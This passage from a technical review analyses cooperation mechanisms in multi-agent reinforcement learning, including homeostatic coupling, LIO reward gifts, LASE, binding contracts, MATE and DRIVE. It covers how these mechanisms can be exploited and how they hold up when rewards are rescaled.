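A coupled agent also stops helping once its partner's need is met. If the partner is less than 0.05 below its set point, another meal would leave it further from the set point than before. An agent that values others' apples in Cleanup has no such stopping point, since each extra apple counts as much as the last. But the designer has to choose a sensible set point, because a coupled agent won't help its partner get anything beyond it.

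To help at the right time, the agent also has to sense the partner's state. Yoshida and Man's possessors needed this information during training, when it determined their reward. In the five-position task, those that were coupled to the partner but couldn't observe it fed it at many different energy levels, so its drive varied widely. Sanyal's agent uses the partner's distress to score every plan, so it always needs the signal.

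### Is coupling more than a social bonus?

Sanyal distinguishes coupling from adding a term for the partner's welfare to the agent's score, and says coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus." Sanyal supports this by arguing that the partner's state affects the agent's internal state before planning begins, with no separate welfare term in the score, and that helping disappears when the coupling is cut.

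The published scores allow a test of the first argument. The table breaks down the score for passing minus the score for eating in the one-step task. It omits salience because salience contributed nothing.

| Part of the score | No coupling | *w* = 0.95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.500 | −0.100 | +0.400 |
| Arousal | 0.150 | 0.208 | +0.058 |
| Budget error | −0.050 | −0.031 | +0.019 |
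| Total | −0.400 | 0.077 | +0.477 |

The budget error does contain a welfare term. The score subtracts 0.4 times the coupled distress, which is the agent's own distress plus *w* times the partner's. But this term accounts for only 0.019 of the 0.477 change. Most of the switch comes from valence, which depends on the partner's distress less directly.

Even so, the planner acts only on the score. If a designer wrote the same dependence on the partner's energy directly into the score, the agent would make the same choices. The added term might not be a simple weighted sum, but it would still be a built-in reward for the partner's welfare.

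The second argument doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. An agent with an ordinary welfare bonus would also stop helping if the bonus were set to zero or based on the wrong partner's energy. These tests show that helping depends on the coupling, but not that the coupling differs from a bonus.

In Sanyal's equations, the partner's distress changes the agent's estimate of its own energy, which a bonus added only to the score wouldn't do. This is the one real difference between the two methods. The controller predicts the agent's energy by subtracting a multiple of the coupled distress from its current estimate. When the partner is in distress, this prediction is lower, so the agent's actual energy exceeds it by more, and the controller corrects its estimate upward. If conditions stayed constant, the estimate would settle above the true value by that same multiple of the coupled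 distress. An agent next to a starving partner would therefore underestimate its own hunger, and it is hard to see why a designer would want that.

### Gifts of food and gifts of reward

Coupling changes the reward that the helper learns from, whereas a reward gift changes the recipient's. When one of Yoshida and Man's possessors passes food, the food isn't an incentive for the partner to do anything. In the first two tasks, the partner has no actions to choose from.

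In LIO, a giver adds directly to another agent's reward. This isn't possible with a homeostatic agent, because its reward is how much its drive falls. A giver has to change either the agent's body, for example by giving it food, or the signals the agent uses to estimate its drive. Keramati and Gutkin's theory shows how those signals can differ from the body's actual state. Because digestion is slow, they propose that animals use taste and other sensations to estimate how much a meal will reduce their drive, and learn from that estimate.

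This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. It would also explain an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. They learned to peck a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Yet the total amount of water needed to satisfy them was the same by either route.

| What the recipient gets | Meets the need | Rewards the action |
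|---|---|---|
| Food or water by mouth | Yes | Yes |
| Saccharin | No | Yes |
| Water delivered to the stomach | Yes | No |

A gift in LIO is most like saccharin, because it raises the reward that the recipient learns from without otherwise improving its situation. Water delivered to the stomach has the opposite effect, helping the recipient without producing any learning.

An agent can use food as an incentive for another, but food is worth less to the recipient as it eats. Yoshida and Man multiply each drop in drive by 100 in the five-position task, so a meal is worth 9 to an agent whose energy is −0.5 and 1 to an agent whose energy is −0.1. If the recipient loses 1 by cooperating, as in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, a meal can persuade it to cooperate only while its energy is below −0.1. A self-interested agent that uses food as an incentive would therefore have a reason to keep the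 recipient hungry, whereas an agent whose internal state is coupled to the recipient's has a reason to feed it.

### When both agents are coupled

When two agents are coupled to each other, the designer can add to each agent's drive either the other's own drive, which depends only on the other's body, or the other's total drive, which also includes its concern for the first agent. Yoshida and Man use the other's own drive. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two agents' own drives, the first agent's total drive is *d*₁ + *wd*₂, where *w* is the weight on the second agent's drive.

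Coupling to totals creates a loop, because each agent's distress adds to the other's and comes back to it. The totals *T*₁ and *T*₂ must satisfy

*T*₁ = *d*₁ + *wT*₂ and *T*₂ = *d*₂ + *wT*₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *T*₁ = *d*₁ + *wd*₂ + *w*²*T*₁, so

*T*₁ = (*d*₁ + *wd*₂) ÷ (1 − *w*²)

This is the earlier total multiplied by 1/(1 − *w*²). The multiplier is 1.33 at *w* = 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as *w* approaches 1.

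For two agents with the same fixed *w*, the multiplier changes the size of the rewards but not which outcome is better, since the partner's drive still counts *w* times as much as the agent's own. A learning rate that suits *w* = 0.5 would be about four times too large at *w* = 0.9, unless the learning algorithm rescales the rewards. In a controller like Sanyal's, which limits energy estimates to between 0 and 1, very large drives would push the predictions to the limit and hide differences between plans.

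Economists have studied the same loop in people who care about one another's happiness. In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) argues that someone who is glad when another person is happy should care about that person's overall happiness, not just their material payoff. Jamison derives the same multiplier and shows that the process settles when both weights are between −1 and 1. With weights of 2 and payoffs of 1 each, the equations are solved when both people's happiness is −1, but if each keeps updating in response to the other, their happiness grows forever.

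Jamison's model also shows that when an agent cares about another player's total utility, its concern for that player's payoff can depend on that player's motives. Suppose an altruist gives equal weight to its own payoff and the other player's total utility. If the other player is selfish, the two payoffs count equally. If the other player is an identical altruist, solving the equations gives a weight of 2/3 on the altruist's own payoff and 1/3 on the other's. The altruist therefore has less reason to cooperate with another altruist than with a selfish player. Jamison explains that a defection hurts an altruistic victim less, because the victim takes some comfort in the defector's gain.

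With three or more agents, the loop changes their priorities even if they all have the same *w*. Suppose each of three agents adds 0.4 times the totals of the other two to its own drive, and only the first is hungry, with a drive of 1. Solving the three equations gives the first agent a total of 2.14 and the others 1.43 each. By symmetry, each agent gives another's need 1.43 ÷ 2.14 = 0.67 times the weight of its own, instead of the 0.4 the designer chose. With *N* agents, the totals grow without limit as *w* approaches 1/(*N* − 1), which is 1/2 for three agents. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, used matrix theory to study when such systems are well behaved for any number of people.

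Coupling each agent to the others' drives avoids these problems, but only if the signal it receives reflects only those drives. Yoshida and Man's agents meet this condition because each agent's expression depends only on its own energy. If the expression also showed the agent's distress about its partner's hunger, a partner that decoded it would be responding partly to its own hunger.

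## Who can be exploited, and how

In the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with *w* above 1/2 cooperates with everybody, even a partner that always defects. The agent's utility is its own extrinsic reward plus *w* times its partner's. With *w* = 0.6, cooperating with this partner is worth −3 + 0.6 × 0 = −3, and defecting is worth −2 + 0.6 × (−2) = −3.2. The agent therefore cooperates and receives an extrinsic reward of −3 a round, although defecting would give it −2. More training won't change this, because the agent already maximizes the reward it learns from.

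An agent that cooperates in return for reward gifts can also get −3 if its partner stops giving them. These losses usually don't continue forever, because the agent learns from them and should eventually go back to defecting.

### Three ways of counting the loss

The table shows what each agent gets by cooperating with a defector, and then what it would get by refusing.

| Cooperating agent | Extrinsic reward | Including gifts | Own utility |
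|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in concern, *w* = 0.6 | −3 vs. −2 | −3 vs. −2 | −3 vs. −3.2 |
| Paid 1.5 a round | −3 vs. −2 | −1.5 vs. −2 | −1.5 vs. −2 |
| No longer paid | −3 vs. −2 | −3 vs. −2 | −3 vs. −2 |

Extrinsic reward is a better test than utility of whether an agent with built-in concern for others is exploited. The agent isn't exploited by the measure of its own utility, but neither is any agent that succeeds in maximizing its utility, whatever its partner does to it. A designer could therefore make the agent count as unexploited just by raising *w*, its concern for others. For an agent that receives reward gifts, extrinsic reward alone is too strict a test, because it would class the agent as exploited even when gifts compensate it well for its work, so gifts have to count too.

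When one agent exploits the other, the pair earns −3 in total, which is better than the −4 they earn if both defect. A designer who controls both agents may accept that, but the owner of the exploited agent probably won't.

Not every built-in motive has this weakness. An agent with guilt but no envy still defects against a constant defector, because guilt penalizes it only for being ahead. It can be exploited if it starts out better off than its partner, as in Demir and colleagues' version of the game.

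### When the payment stops

How long an unpaid agent goes on working depends on how settled its policy is. It can discover that defecting is better only by defecting now and then. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*), where *θ* is a weight that it learns. Without a gift, cooperating costs it 1, and the average policy-gradient update lowers *θ* by *βp*(1 − *p*) per round. This is a tiny amount when *p* is close to 1. If we treat the updates as continuous, the number of rounds until *p* falls to 1/2 is

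(2*θ* + e^*θ* − e^−*θ*) ÷ *β*

where *θ* is the starting value. With *β* = 0.1, an agent that cooperates 99% of the time (*θ* = 4.6) takes about 1,080 rounds, and one that cooperates 99.9% of the time (*θ* = 6.9) takes about 10,100. The payer has a reason to pay until the habit is firm and then stop.

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, looked for this effect in agents trained with LIO, the method in which a giver predicts how its gifts will change the recipient's next update. The thesis measures exploitation as

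max(0, return as an independent learner − return with LIO)

An agent's return is its total reward over an episode. With LIO, this includes the gifts it receives, and giving gifts lowers its return.

The main test was a two-agent Escape Room with a prize of 1.1 instead of 10. With the original prize, independent learners both go to the door and lose 1 each. An unpaid agent at the lever also loses 1, so the measure would show no exploitation even if its partner collected 10. With the smaller prize, independent learners stay where they are and get 0, so the unpaid agent's loss shows up in the measure. A weakness of the measure is that the amount of exploitation recorded depends on how well the agents learn on their own.

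In the modified game, LIO led one agent to pull the lever while the other took the prize. The first agent kept pulling the lever after the payments stopped and ended with less than 0. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' one-sided Escape Room, the recipient's average reward stayed below 0.

Chelărescu then let agents refuse gifts through an extra action taken alongside an ordinary one. The giver still lost reward when a gift was refused. Exploitation disappeared, but the agents also stopped cooperating, and both stayed in the starting position and got 0.

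This doesn't show that a right to refuse must end cooperation. Cooperation in this game yields a surplus of only 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so a payment that leaves neither agent worse off must be between 1 and 1.1. With the original prize, it could be anywhere between 1 and 10.

Agents also have trouble learning to refuse gifts, because turning down a positive gift always lowers their reward in the current episode. Any benefit comes later, if the payer responds by offering more or the agent avoids learning a habit that would lower its later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning misses this benefit for the same reason it misses the benefit of giving. Chelărescu suggests that the recipient should also look ahead, by predicting how accepting a gift will change its own policy.

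### When the payer loses

The result was reversed in Cleanup. With LIO, one of Chelărescu's two agents cleaned while the other collected apples and gave it reward. The cleaner ended with a return of about +100 and the giver with about −60, whereas independent learners got about +5 each. Cooperation raised the pair's total from 10 to 40 but left the giver 65 worse off than if both had learned independently. If the cleaner collected no apples, the giver earned about 40 and gave away 100.

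Unlike the agent at the lever, the cleaner stopped cooperating whenever the payer tried to cut its payments far enough to come out ahead. The right to refuse gifts can't help here, because the exploited agent is the one giving them.

LIO's small penalty for giving rewards may explain the excessive giving. Chelărescu kept the default settings, and Yang and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of only 0.0001 in their Cleanup experiments. An agent could therefore give away far more reward than the apples were worth with almost no penalty.

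The thesis is a small study of one method with two agents. It doesn't state the number of training runs, and the main result comes from a game with an unusually small surplus. It is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it provides little information about how common they are.

### Paying partners for what they contribute

A payer can limit its losses by paying only for help it has actually received. Kong and colleagues' method, LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy), gives each partner a share of the giver's own reward. For partner *j* in a group of *N* agents, the share is

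[*Q*(*a*) − Σ *π*(*a*′) *Q*(*a*′)] ÷ [(*N* − 1) × (*Q*max − *Q*min)]

*Q*(*a*) is the giver's estimate of its own future reward given what everybody did. *Q*(*a*′) is the same estimate if partner *j* had taken action *a*′ and the others had not changed theirs, and *π*(*a*′) is the probability the giver assigned to *a*′. *Q*max and *Q*min are the estimates for the partner's most and least helpful actions. A negative result counts as zero, so an agent that does worse than expected gets nothing but isn't penalized.

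The giver predicts a partner's action with two networks. One estimates what the partner can see, and the other predicts what the partner would do in that position. Dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the giver from promising more than its whole reward.

Kong and colleagues tested a LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted partners: one that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random. The agent learned to give a larger share to the cleaner than to the apple collector, which shows that it can tell them apart. Because scripted partners don't learn, the test doesn't show that gifts can reform a defector.

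Kong and colleagues also placed a single LASE agent with three selfish learners and compared it with an agent trained to maximize the whole group's reward, which amounts to a built-in motive with *w* = 1. Both agents raised the group's reward to a similar level, while a group of four selfish learners earned almost nothing. The group-reward agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while its partners ate the apples. The LASE agent's gifts led one of the selfish learners to clean, so the LASE agent could collect apples along with the other two.

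The group-reward agent cleaned for the others and got no share of the benefit it created, but by the definition used here it was hardly exploited, because it would have earned almost nothing even if it had refused to clean. In a group of four such agents, two earned all the reward, and equality was about 0.50, compared with 0.80 for four LASE agents. These equality figures come from a single run of each method.

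LASE protects the giver better than it protects a reliable helper, whose share shrinks as its help becomes more predictable. With two agents, if the giver correctly predicts that its partner will help with probability *p*, the partner gets a share of 1 − *p* each time it helps. Its average share is *p*(1 − *p*) if the giver's reward stays the same from step to step. A partner that helps half the time averages 25%, one that helps 90% of the time averages 9%, and one that always helps gets nothing, so a self-interested partner would have a reason to be unpredictable.

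This may be why LASE agents didn't always cooperate in Kong and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and defecting against a cooperator is worth 1.2. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the update for two identical agents is proportional to 1 − 1.2*p*, so cooperation should settle at *p* = 1/1.2, or about 83%. The trained agents settled at about 93%.

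### The Samaritan's dilemma

The *w* = 0.6 agent has a weakness that the economist James Buchanan described and named in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted 2025), long before anyone built such an agent. In the dilemma, a Samaritan decides whether to help, and a recipient decides how much to work. The table, which Sescon reproduces in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, shows how each player ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the Samaritan's ranking first.

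| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Samaritan helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Samaritan doesn't help** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. Knowing this, the recipient works less, and the Samaritan gets 3 instead of 4. If the Samaritan could commit to helping only those who work, the recipient would get 3 for working and 1 for idling, and so would work. But if the recipient idled anyway, the Samaritan would get only 1 by withholding help, compared with 3 by helping.

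The agent with *w* = 0.6 has the same problem. Defecting to punish its partner lowers its utility from −3 to −3.2 a round, a loss of 0.2. Mutual cooperation would give it −1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.6, which is 1.4 better than −3. If punishment taught the partner to cooperate, one round of mutual cooperation would make up for seven rounds of punishment. For this to work, the agent has to consider future rounds and its partner has to be able to learn. According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to accept this kind of short-term pain, and suggested rules and institutions as a substitute for courage.

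Buchanan also assumed that the Samaritan gets no satisfaction from the giving itself. A Samaritan who gets enough satisfaction from giving is content to be used, and the dilemma disappears, although one side still does all the giving. Marciano (2022), in *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective*, finds that above a certain level of altruism this outcome is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player can be made better off without making the other worse off. The same is true of our agent and its defecting partner, because they get −3 and 0 by their own utilities and every other outcome is worse for the partner. A designer who checks only whether the agents are satisfied would therefore find nothing to fix.

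Concern for others also makes punishment less credible. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. An altruist may then do something wasteful to protect itself from being exploited later, and everybody can end up worse off than if nobody had been altruistic.

The fining beam in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest takes 1 from the user and 50 from the target. To an agent with *w* = 0.6, firing it is worth −1 − 0.6 × 50 = −31, so only a very large later benefit would justify it. An envious agent, by contrast, gains from firing.

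Help doesn't always discourage effort. Sescon examines 12 combinations of strategies and finds the dilemma in only two, both involving help that replaces the recipient's own work. In one of the paper's illustrations, a farmer who works four hours a day cuts back to two after receiving more food than the family lacks. With spare land, a tractor and training, the same farmer works eight hours. Sescon's data on Philippine households fit both patterns. Gifts and remittances were associated with shorter working hours overall, but with longer hours among people who already worked a lot.

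For agents with coupled internal states, food is a substitute of this kind, because an agent that gets fed has less reason to look for food. If the partner can forage but doesn't, a helper with *w* = 0.5 still feeds it whenever the partner's deficit is more than twice the helper's own, minus 0.05. The partner can therefore live off the helper indefinitely if it tolerates being about twice as hungry as the helper. Yoshida and Man's first two tasks couldn't show this, because the partner had no way to feed itself.

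The order of moves matters as well. In the standard account of the Samaritan's dilemma, an altruist gets its best outcome only by acting first, so that the selfish party responds to help that is already fixed. In the "rotten kid theorem", the altruist does best by acting last. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2006) shows that neither rule holds in general. The altruist gets its best outcome by acting first if each selfish agent's action affects, at the margin, only that agent's own payoff, and by acting last if a selfish agent can't manipulate how much the altruist must give up to raise that agent's payoff. Agents in Cleanup don't meet the first condition, because cleaning benefits everyone.

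### Why voluntary payments can fail

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that payments can work badly even when payers have to keep their promises. In its model, all players first announce binding promises of the form "if these actions are taken, I will pay you this much," and then play the game. Everybody knows all the payoffs and promises, and making a promise costs nothing.

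Their main example is a public good to which two players can each contribute 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Other contributes | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises the other 2 for contributing, neither can do better than to contribute, and each gets 2. But these promises are unstable. Suppose the column player leaves its promise unchanged, while the row player instead offers to pay it slightly more than 1 for each contribution, whoever makes it. The row player now does better by not contributing, whatever the other does. The column player still does better by contributing, because the payment slightly exceeds the 1 it loses by doing so. The row player ends up with almost 3, a gain of almost 1, and the column player with almost 0. The pair's total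 falls from 4 to 3.

The trick works because a player needs a smaller gift to cooperate when the giver defects. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 2, from 4 to 2, if the other player contributes, but by only 1 if the other doesn't.

Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test. A player's solo payoff is the most it could secure if it alone could make promises, which is 3 in this game. With two players, an outcome can last only if each gets at least its solo payoff. Here the players would need a total of 3 + 3 = 6, but the best possible total is 4, so no outcome passes the test.

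Our Prisoner's Dilemma only just passes the test. A lone payer can defect and buy cooperation for slightly over 1, so its solo payoff is 0 − 1 = −1. The two solo payoffs add up to −2, exactly the total from mutual cooperation. This test is only a necessary condition, and the full condition also accounts for the promises needed to deter defection. The game meets that too, because when each player promises to pay 1 if it defects against a cooperator, neither can get more than −1 by changing its promises. Yang and colleagues' proof that LIO agents learn to cooperate in this game therefore can't be extended to social dilemmas in general without further argument.

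Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, binding promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. A player can commit to an action by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it does anything else. With only two players, the other player could cancel this promise by offering to pay the money back. With two recipients, whoever wanted to cancel it would receive one payment but have to refund two. A third party with no stake in the game can therefore help two players cooperate by holding a deposit.

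### Binding contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts prevent agents from withholding promised payments. Any agent can veto a contract, but once all of them accept it, the environment transfers the reward. The agents can still act as they like. In Chelărescu's Escape Room, for example, a contract to pay 1.05 for pulling the lever would leave each agent with 0.05.

If the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium provably gives the group its highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. The theorem assumes that agents can see the full state of the game and that the contract can depend on the state and on everybody's actions.

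Every other agent will veto a contract that gives it less than it would get without one. The proposer can keep the rest, so it gains most by making the total as large as possible. In Jackson and Wilkie's public good game, the other player gets 0 without a contract and the best total is 4. A proposer can therefore get close to 4 by having both players contribute and charging the other a signing fee of about 2, which is more than the 3 it could get by manipulating promises. The results differ because Jackson and Wilkie let each player make promises that the other can't veto. Christoffersen and colleagues also find that their own guarantee fails if two or more agents can propose contracts.

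However, the proposer takes the entire gain. In the opening game, it can require its partner to transfer 1 on signing, which leaves the proposer with 0 and the partner with −2, the same as the partner would get if both defected. The partner neither gains nor loses by agreeing, so it isn't exploited. Limiting the size of transfers would make the result fairer but might lower the total payoff.

The right to veto protects an agent only if its utility gives enough weight to its own losses. Suppose a selfish partner proposes a contract to our *w* = 0.6 agent. Without a contract, the partner exploits the agent, whose extrinsic reward and utility are both −3. Mutual cooperation would raise its utility to −1.6, a gain of 1.4, and each unit of reward it gives its partner lowers its utility by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It would therefore agree to give up to 1.4 ÷ 0.4 = 3.5 units. Its extrinsic reward would then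 be −1 − 3.5 = −4.5, which is worse than the −3 it gets without a contract.

In the experiments, the researchers wrote the general form of each contract by hand and let the agents choose a number. In Cleanup, the number was the payment per piece of waste removed, from 0 to 0.2. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. In a third game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance lost 100 for every step of delay and each car lost 1, so the ambulance could pay the cars to let it through.

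Agents had trouble judging a contract before they had learned to play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then froze how they played and trained them to propose and accept contracts. Over five runs with groups of two, four and eight agents, this method matched or beat a single controller of all the agents in nearly every case across these three games. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where the map was so large that the agents rarely got in each other's way and selfish learners did best.

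These results assume perfect enforcement. A contract between agents with different owners would need someone to observe the relevant actions and transfer the reward, and it wouldn't help an agent whose partner refuses to sign.

### Buying behavior and faking need

Reward gifts and built-in concern for others expose agents to different kinds of exploitation. A reward gift lets one agent directly change the reward another learns from. In LIO, the recipient cannot check whether the behavior a gift rewards is good for itself or the group. If an action lowers the recipient's own reward by less than the maximum gift, a giver can teach it that action, even if the action harms a third agent.

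The low weight on costs makes this worse, since a giver could give 1.1 in reward for sabotage that is worth only 0.5 to it. This follows from how LIO works, but the experiments described here show only two kinds of harm from gifts: a worker that keeps working without receiving them, and a giver that gives away too much. Where payments depend on agents' reports of how well they are doing, agents could also exploit the system by misreporting.

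An agent with built-in concern acts on signs of how others are doing, so wrong signs can mislead it even though it doesn't have to accept reward from anybody. Bad information stopped Sanyal's coupled agents from helping and stopped the inequity-averse agents of Mohamed and colleagues from cooperating. Neither false signal came from a partner trying to gain from it.

Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't fake their expressions either, because a fixed network turned each agent's energy into its expression. If a partner at its set point could display the expression for an energy of −0.5, a helper with *w* = 0.5 would keep giving it food until the helper's own deficit reached (0.5 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.275. If the partner displayed the expression for an energy of −1, the limit would be 0.525.

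When the helper is 0.2 below its set point, it gives up a meal worth 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.03. It expects the partner's drive to fall by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.09, half of which counts toward its own reward. But the partner's drive rises by 0.01, because the partner wasn't hungry. The helper's own hunger limits how much it can be defrauded. The *w* = 0.6 agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no such limit, because it loses the same amount each round however much it has already lost.

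If the helper's reward depended on the partner's true drive, as in Yoshida and Man's simplest tasks, the helper might learn that these meals brought no reward and stop responding to the display. With the decoder, the false expression also determines the helper's reward, so the helper would learn that giving food brought reward.

Better lie detection wouldn't protect a helper from a partner that lets itself go hungry. Buchanan described a passive version of the Samaritan's dilemma, and Sescon explains that the recipient in this version acts to draw help from the Samaritan. The hungry partner's need is real, so the helper would have to know whether the partner could have fed itself.

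## What happens when rewards or partners change

Cooperation can also break down when no agent tries to exploit it. The rewards may change after the agents have learned to cooperate, or an agent may meet a partner unlike those it trained with.

### Rescaling the opening game

Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. In the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, these are 0, −1, −2 and −3. An agent that gives weight *w* to the other player's payoff does better by cooperating when

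- *w* > (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), if the other player cooperates
- *w* > (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*), if the other player defects

Both fractions equal 1/2. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number *c* and then adding *b* leaves the threshold at 1/2, because *b* cancels in each difference and *c* cancels in each fraction.

A gift of fixed size has no such protection. The range of gifts that suits both players changes from 1 to 2 in the original game to *c* to 2*c*, so a gift of 1.5 stays inside it only while *c* is between 0.75 and 1.5. If *c* is higher, the recipient defects. If *c* is lower, the payer ends up worse off than under mutual defection. At *c* = 0.5, for example, the payer gets −1.5 instead of −1.

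The weight *w* reliably sustains cooperation only if both players' payoffs scale by the same factor. If the agent's own payoffs double and its partner's don't, cooperating costs the agent 2 and brings the partner 2, so the threshold for *w* rises to 1. Sanyal's coupled agents stopped rescuing their partners when the metabolic load rose, which also changed the costs and benefits rather than scaling all payoffs equally.

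Not all fixed motives share this protection. The guilt threshold in inequity aversion has it because it is also a ratio of payoff differences, but social value orientation lacks it because its penalty depends on an angle. If all rewards grow tenfold, the angle and the penalty stay the same, so the penalty counts a tenth as much against the agent's own reward. Adding the same amount to everyone's earnings changes the angle itself. If everyone earns 10 more, an agent earning 6 while others average 2 moves from 18° to arctan(12/16), or 37°. McKee and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each game (0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup), and a change in rewards would mean choosing it again.

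### Tokens of a fixed size

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, have agents reward one another with tokens of a fixed value *x*. Their protocol, MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), has three steps:

1. An agent checks whether its latest reward and prospects are at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends a token to every neighbor.
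2. Each neighbor checks whether its own reward plus the token is at least as good as it expected. If so, it replies with a reward of *x*, and otherwise with a penalty of −*x*.
3. Each agent adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its own reward.

Using the lowest reply means that contented neighbors can't outvote a single dissatisfied one. In the opening game, Altmann and colleagues work out that a MATE agent learns from these payoffs:

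| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 + 2*x* | −3 + *x* |
| **Defect** | −*x* | −2 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when the token *x* is above 1/3, and against a defector when *x* is above 1. If all payoffs are multiplied by *c*, these thresholds become *c*/3 and *c*. With a token of 1.5 and doubled payoffs, cooperating is still better against a cooperator but no longer against a defector, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt in which mutual defection is stable again.

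Tokens can also be too large. Phan and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4 in a four-player Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 for taking any coin and the agent whose color matches the coin loses 2 if another agent takes it. Cooperation was highest with a token of 1. With larger tokens, one agent often gave the others tokens to move away and then took the coins itself. In 12-player Harvest, values from 0.5 to 2 worked well, but at 4 most agents got more reward from standing near one another and exchanging tokens than from collecting apples.

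### Exchanging differences instead of tokens

Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), replaces the token with the difference between two agents' rewards. If player 1 keeps defecting while player 2 cooperates, their rewards are 0 and −3.

1. Player 1 is doing at least as well as it expected, so it sends its reward, 0, to player 2 as a request. Player 2 is doing worse than it expected and sends nothing.
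2. Player 2 subtracts the request from its own average reward in the current epoch, a batch of ten episodes. If player 1 has exploited it throughout, the result is −3 − 0 = −3, which it sends back.
3. Player 1 adds the reply to its reward and gets 0 − 3 = −3. Player 2 subtracts the same number and gets −3 + 3 = 0.

The defector and the exploited agent have swapped payoffs. When both cooperate or both defect, the difference between their rewards is 0 and nothing changes.

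| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does. Player 1 gets 0 + (average − 0), which equals player 2's average, so the swap is exact only when that average has fallen to −3. If the two cooperated for half the epoch, the average is −2, and player 1 would still do better by cooperating, which earns −1. If player 2 has come to expect exploitation, it sends a request too, and the adjustment doubles, leaving the defector with −6 and its victim with 3.

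The designer fixes DRIVE's rule, so DRIVE is not a learned reward gift. An agent that is doing well learns from how its neighbor is doing, much like an agent with built-in concern.

Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice in every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and that this remains true under any positive scaling and any shift of rewards that applies to all agents. They prove that MATE lacks this property, since a large enough increase in rewards will outweigh any fixed token. For longer games such as Harvest, they prove that a common rescaling leaves DRIVE's effect on learning unchanged, provided that each agent rescales its returns in every epoch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This theorem does not show that DRIVE always produces cooperation in such games.

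The proof for longer games also leaves out the check that determines whether an agent sends a request. That check compares the latest reward with a learned estimate, which may lag behind a sudden change.

The theorems assume that the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the benefit of cooperating falls from 2 to 0.5 while the cost stays at 1, mutual cooperation gives each player −2.5, which is worse than the −2 for mutual defection, so the players should stop cooperating. A lone defector gets −1.5 and a lone cooperator −3. DRIVE still swaps these two payoffs, so cooperating earns more than defecting against both a cooperator (−2.5 versus −3) and a defector (−1.5 versus −2). Both players therefore keep cooperating, although mutual defection would be better for each of them. An agent with *w* = 0.6 would stop, because its threshold for cooperating has risen to 1/0.5 = 2.

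### Four patterns of change

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and 12-player Harvest. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs. With constant rewards, agents using DRIVE or MATE cooperated most in both versions of the Coin Game and in Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then multiplied the rewards by a factor that changed during training.

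| Pattern | Factor over 4,000 epochs | What it might represent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | From 1 to 5 | Growing demand |
| Exponential decay | From 1 to about 0.02 | Worn sensors |
| Stepwise increase | 10 at first, then 1 more every 1,000 epochs | A move from simulation to reality |
| Damped cosine | Swings between 0 and a shrinking maximum | Irregular human feedback |

None of the four patterns harmed ordinary learners, because rescaling their returns removes the factor. Any harm must therefore come from the incentives a method adds.

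The first three patterns had no significant effect on DRIVE. The fourth caused drops when the factor came close to 0 and the payoffs became almost equal, but DRIVE quickly recovered.

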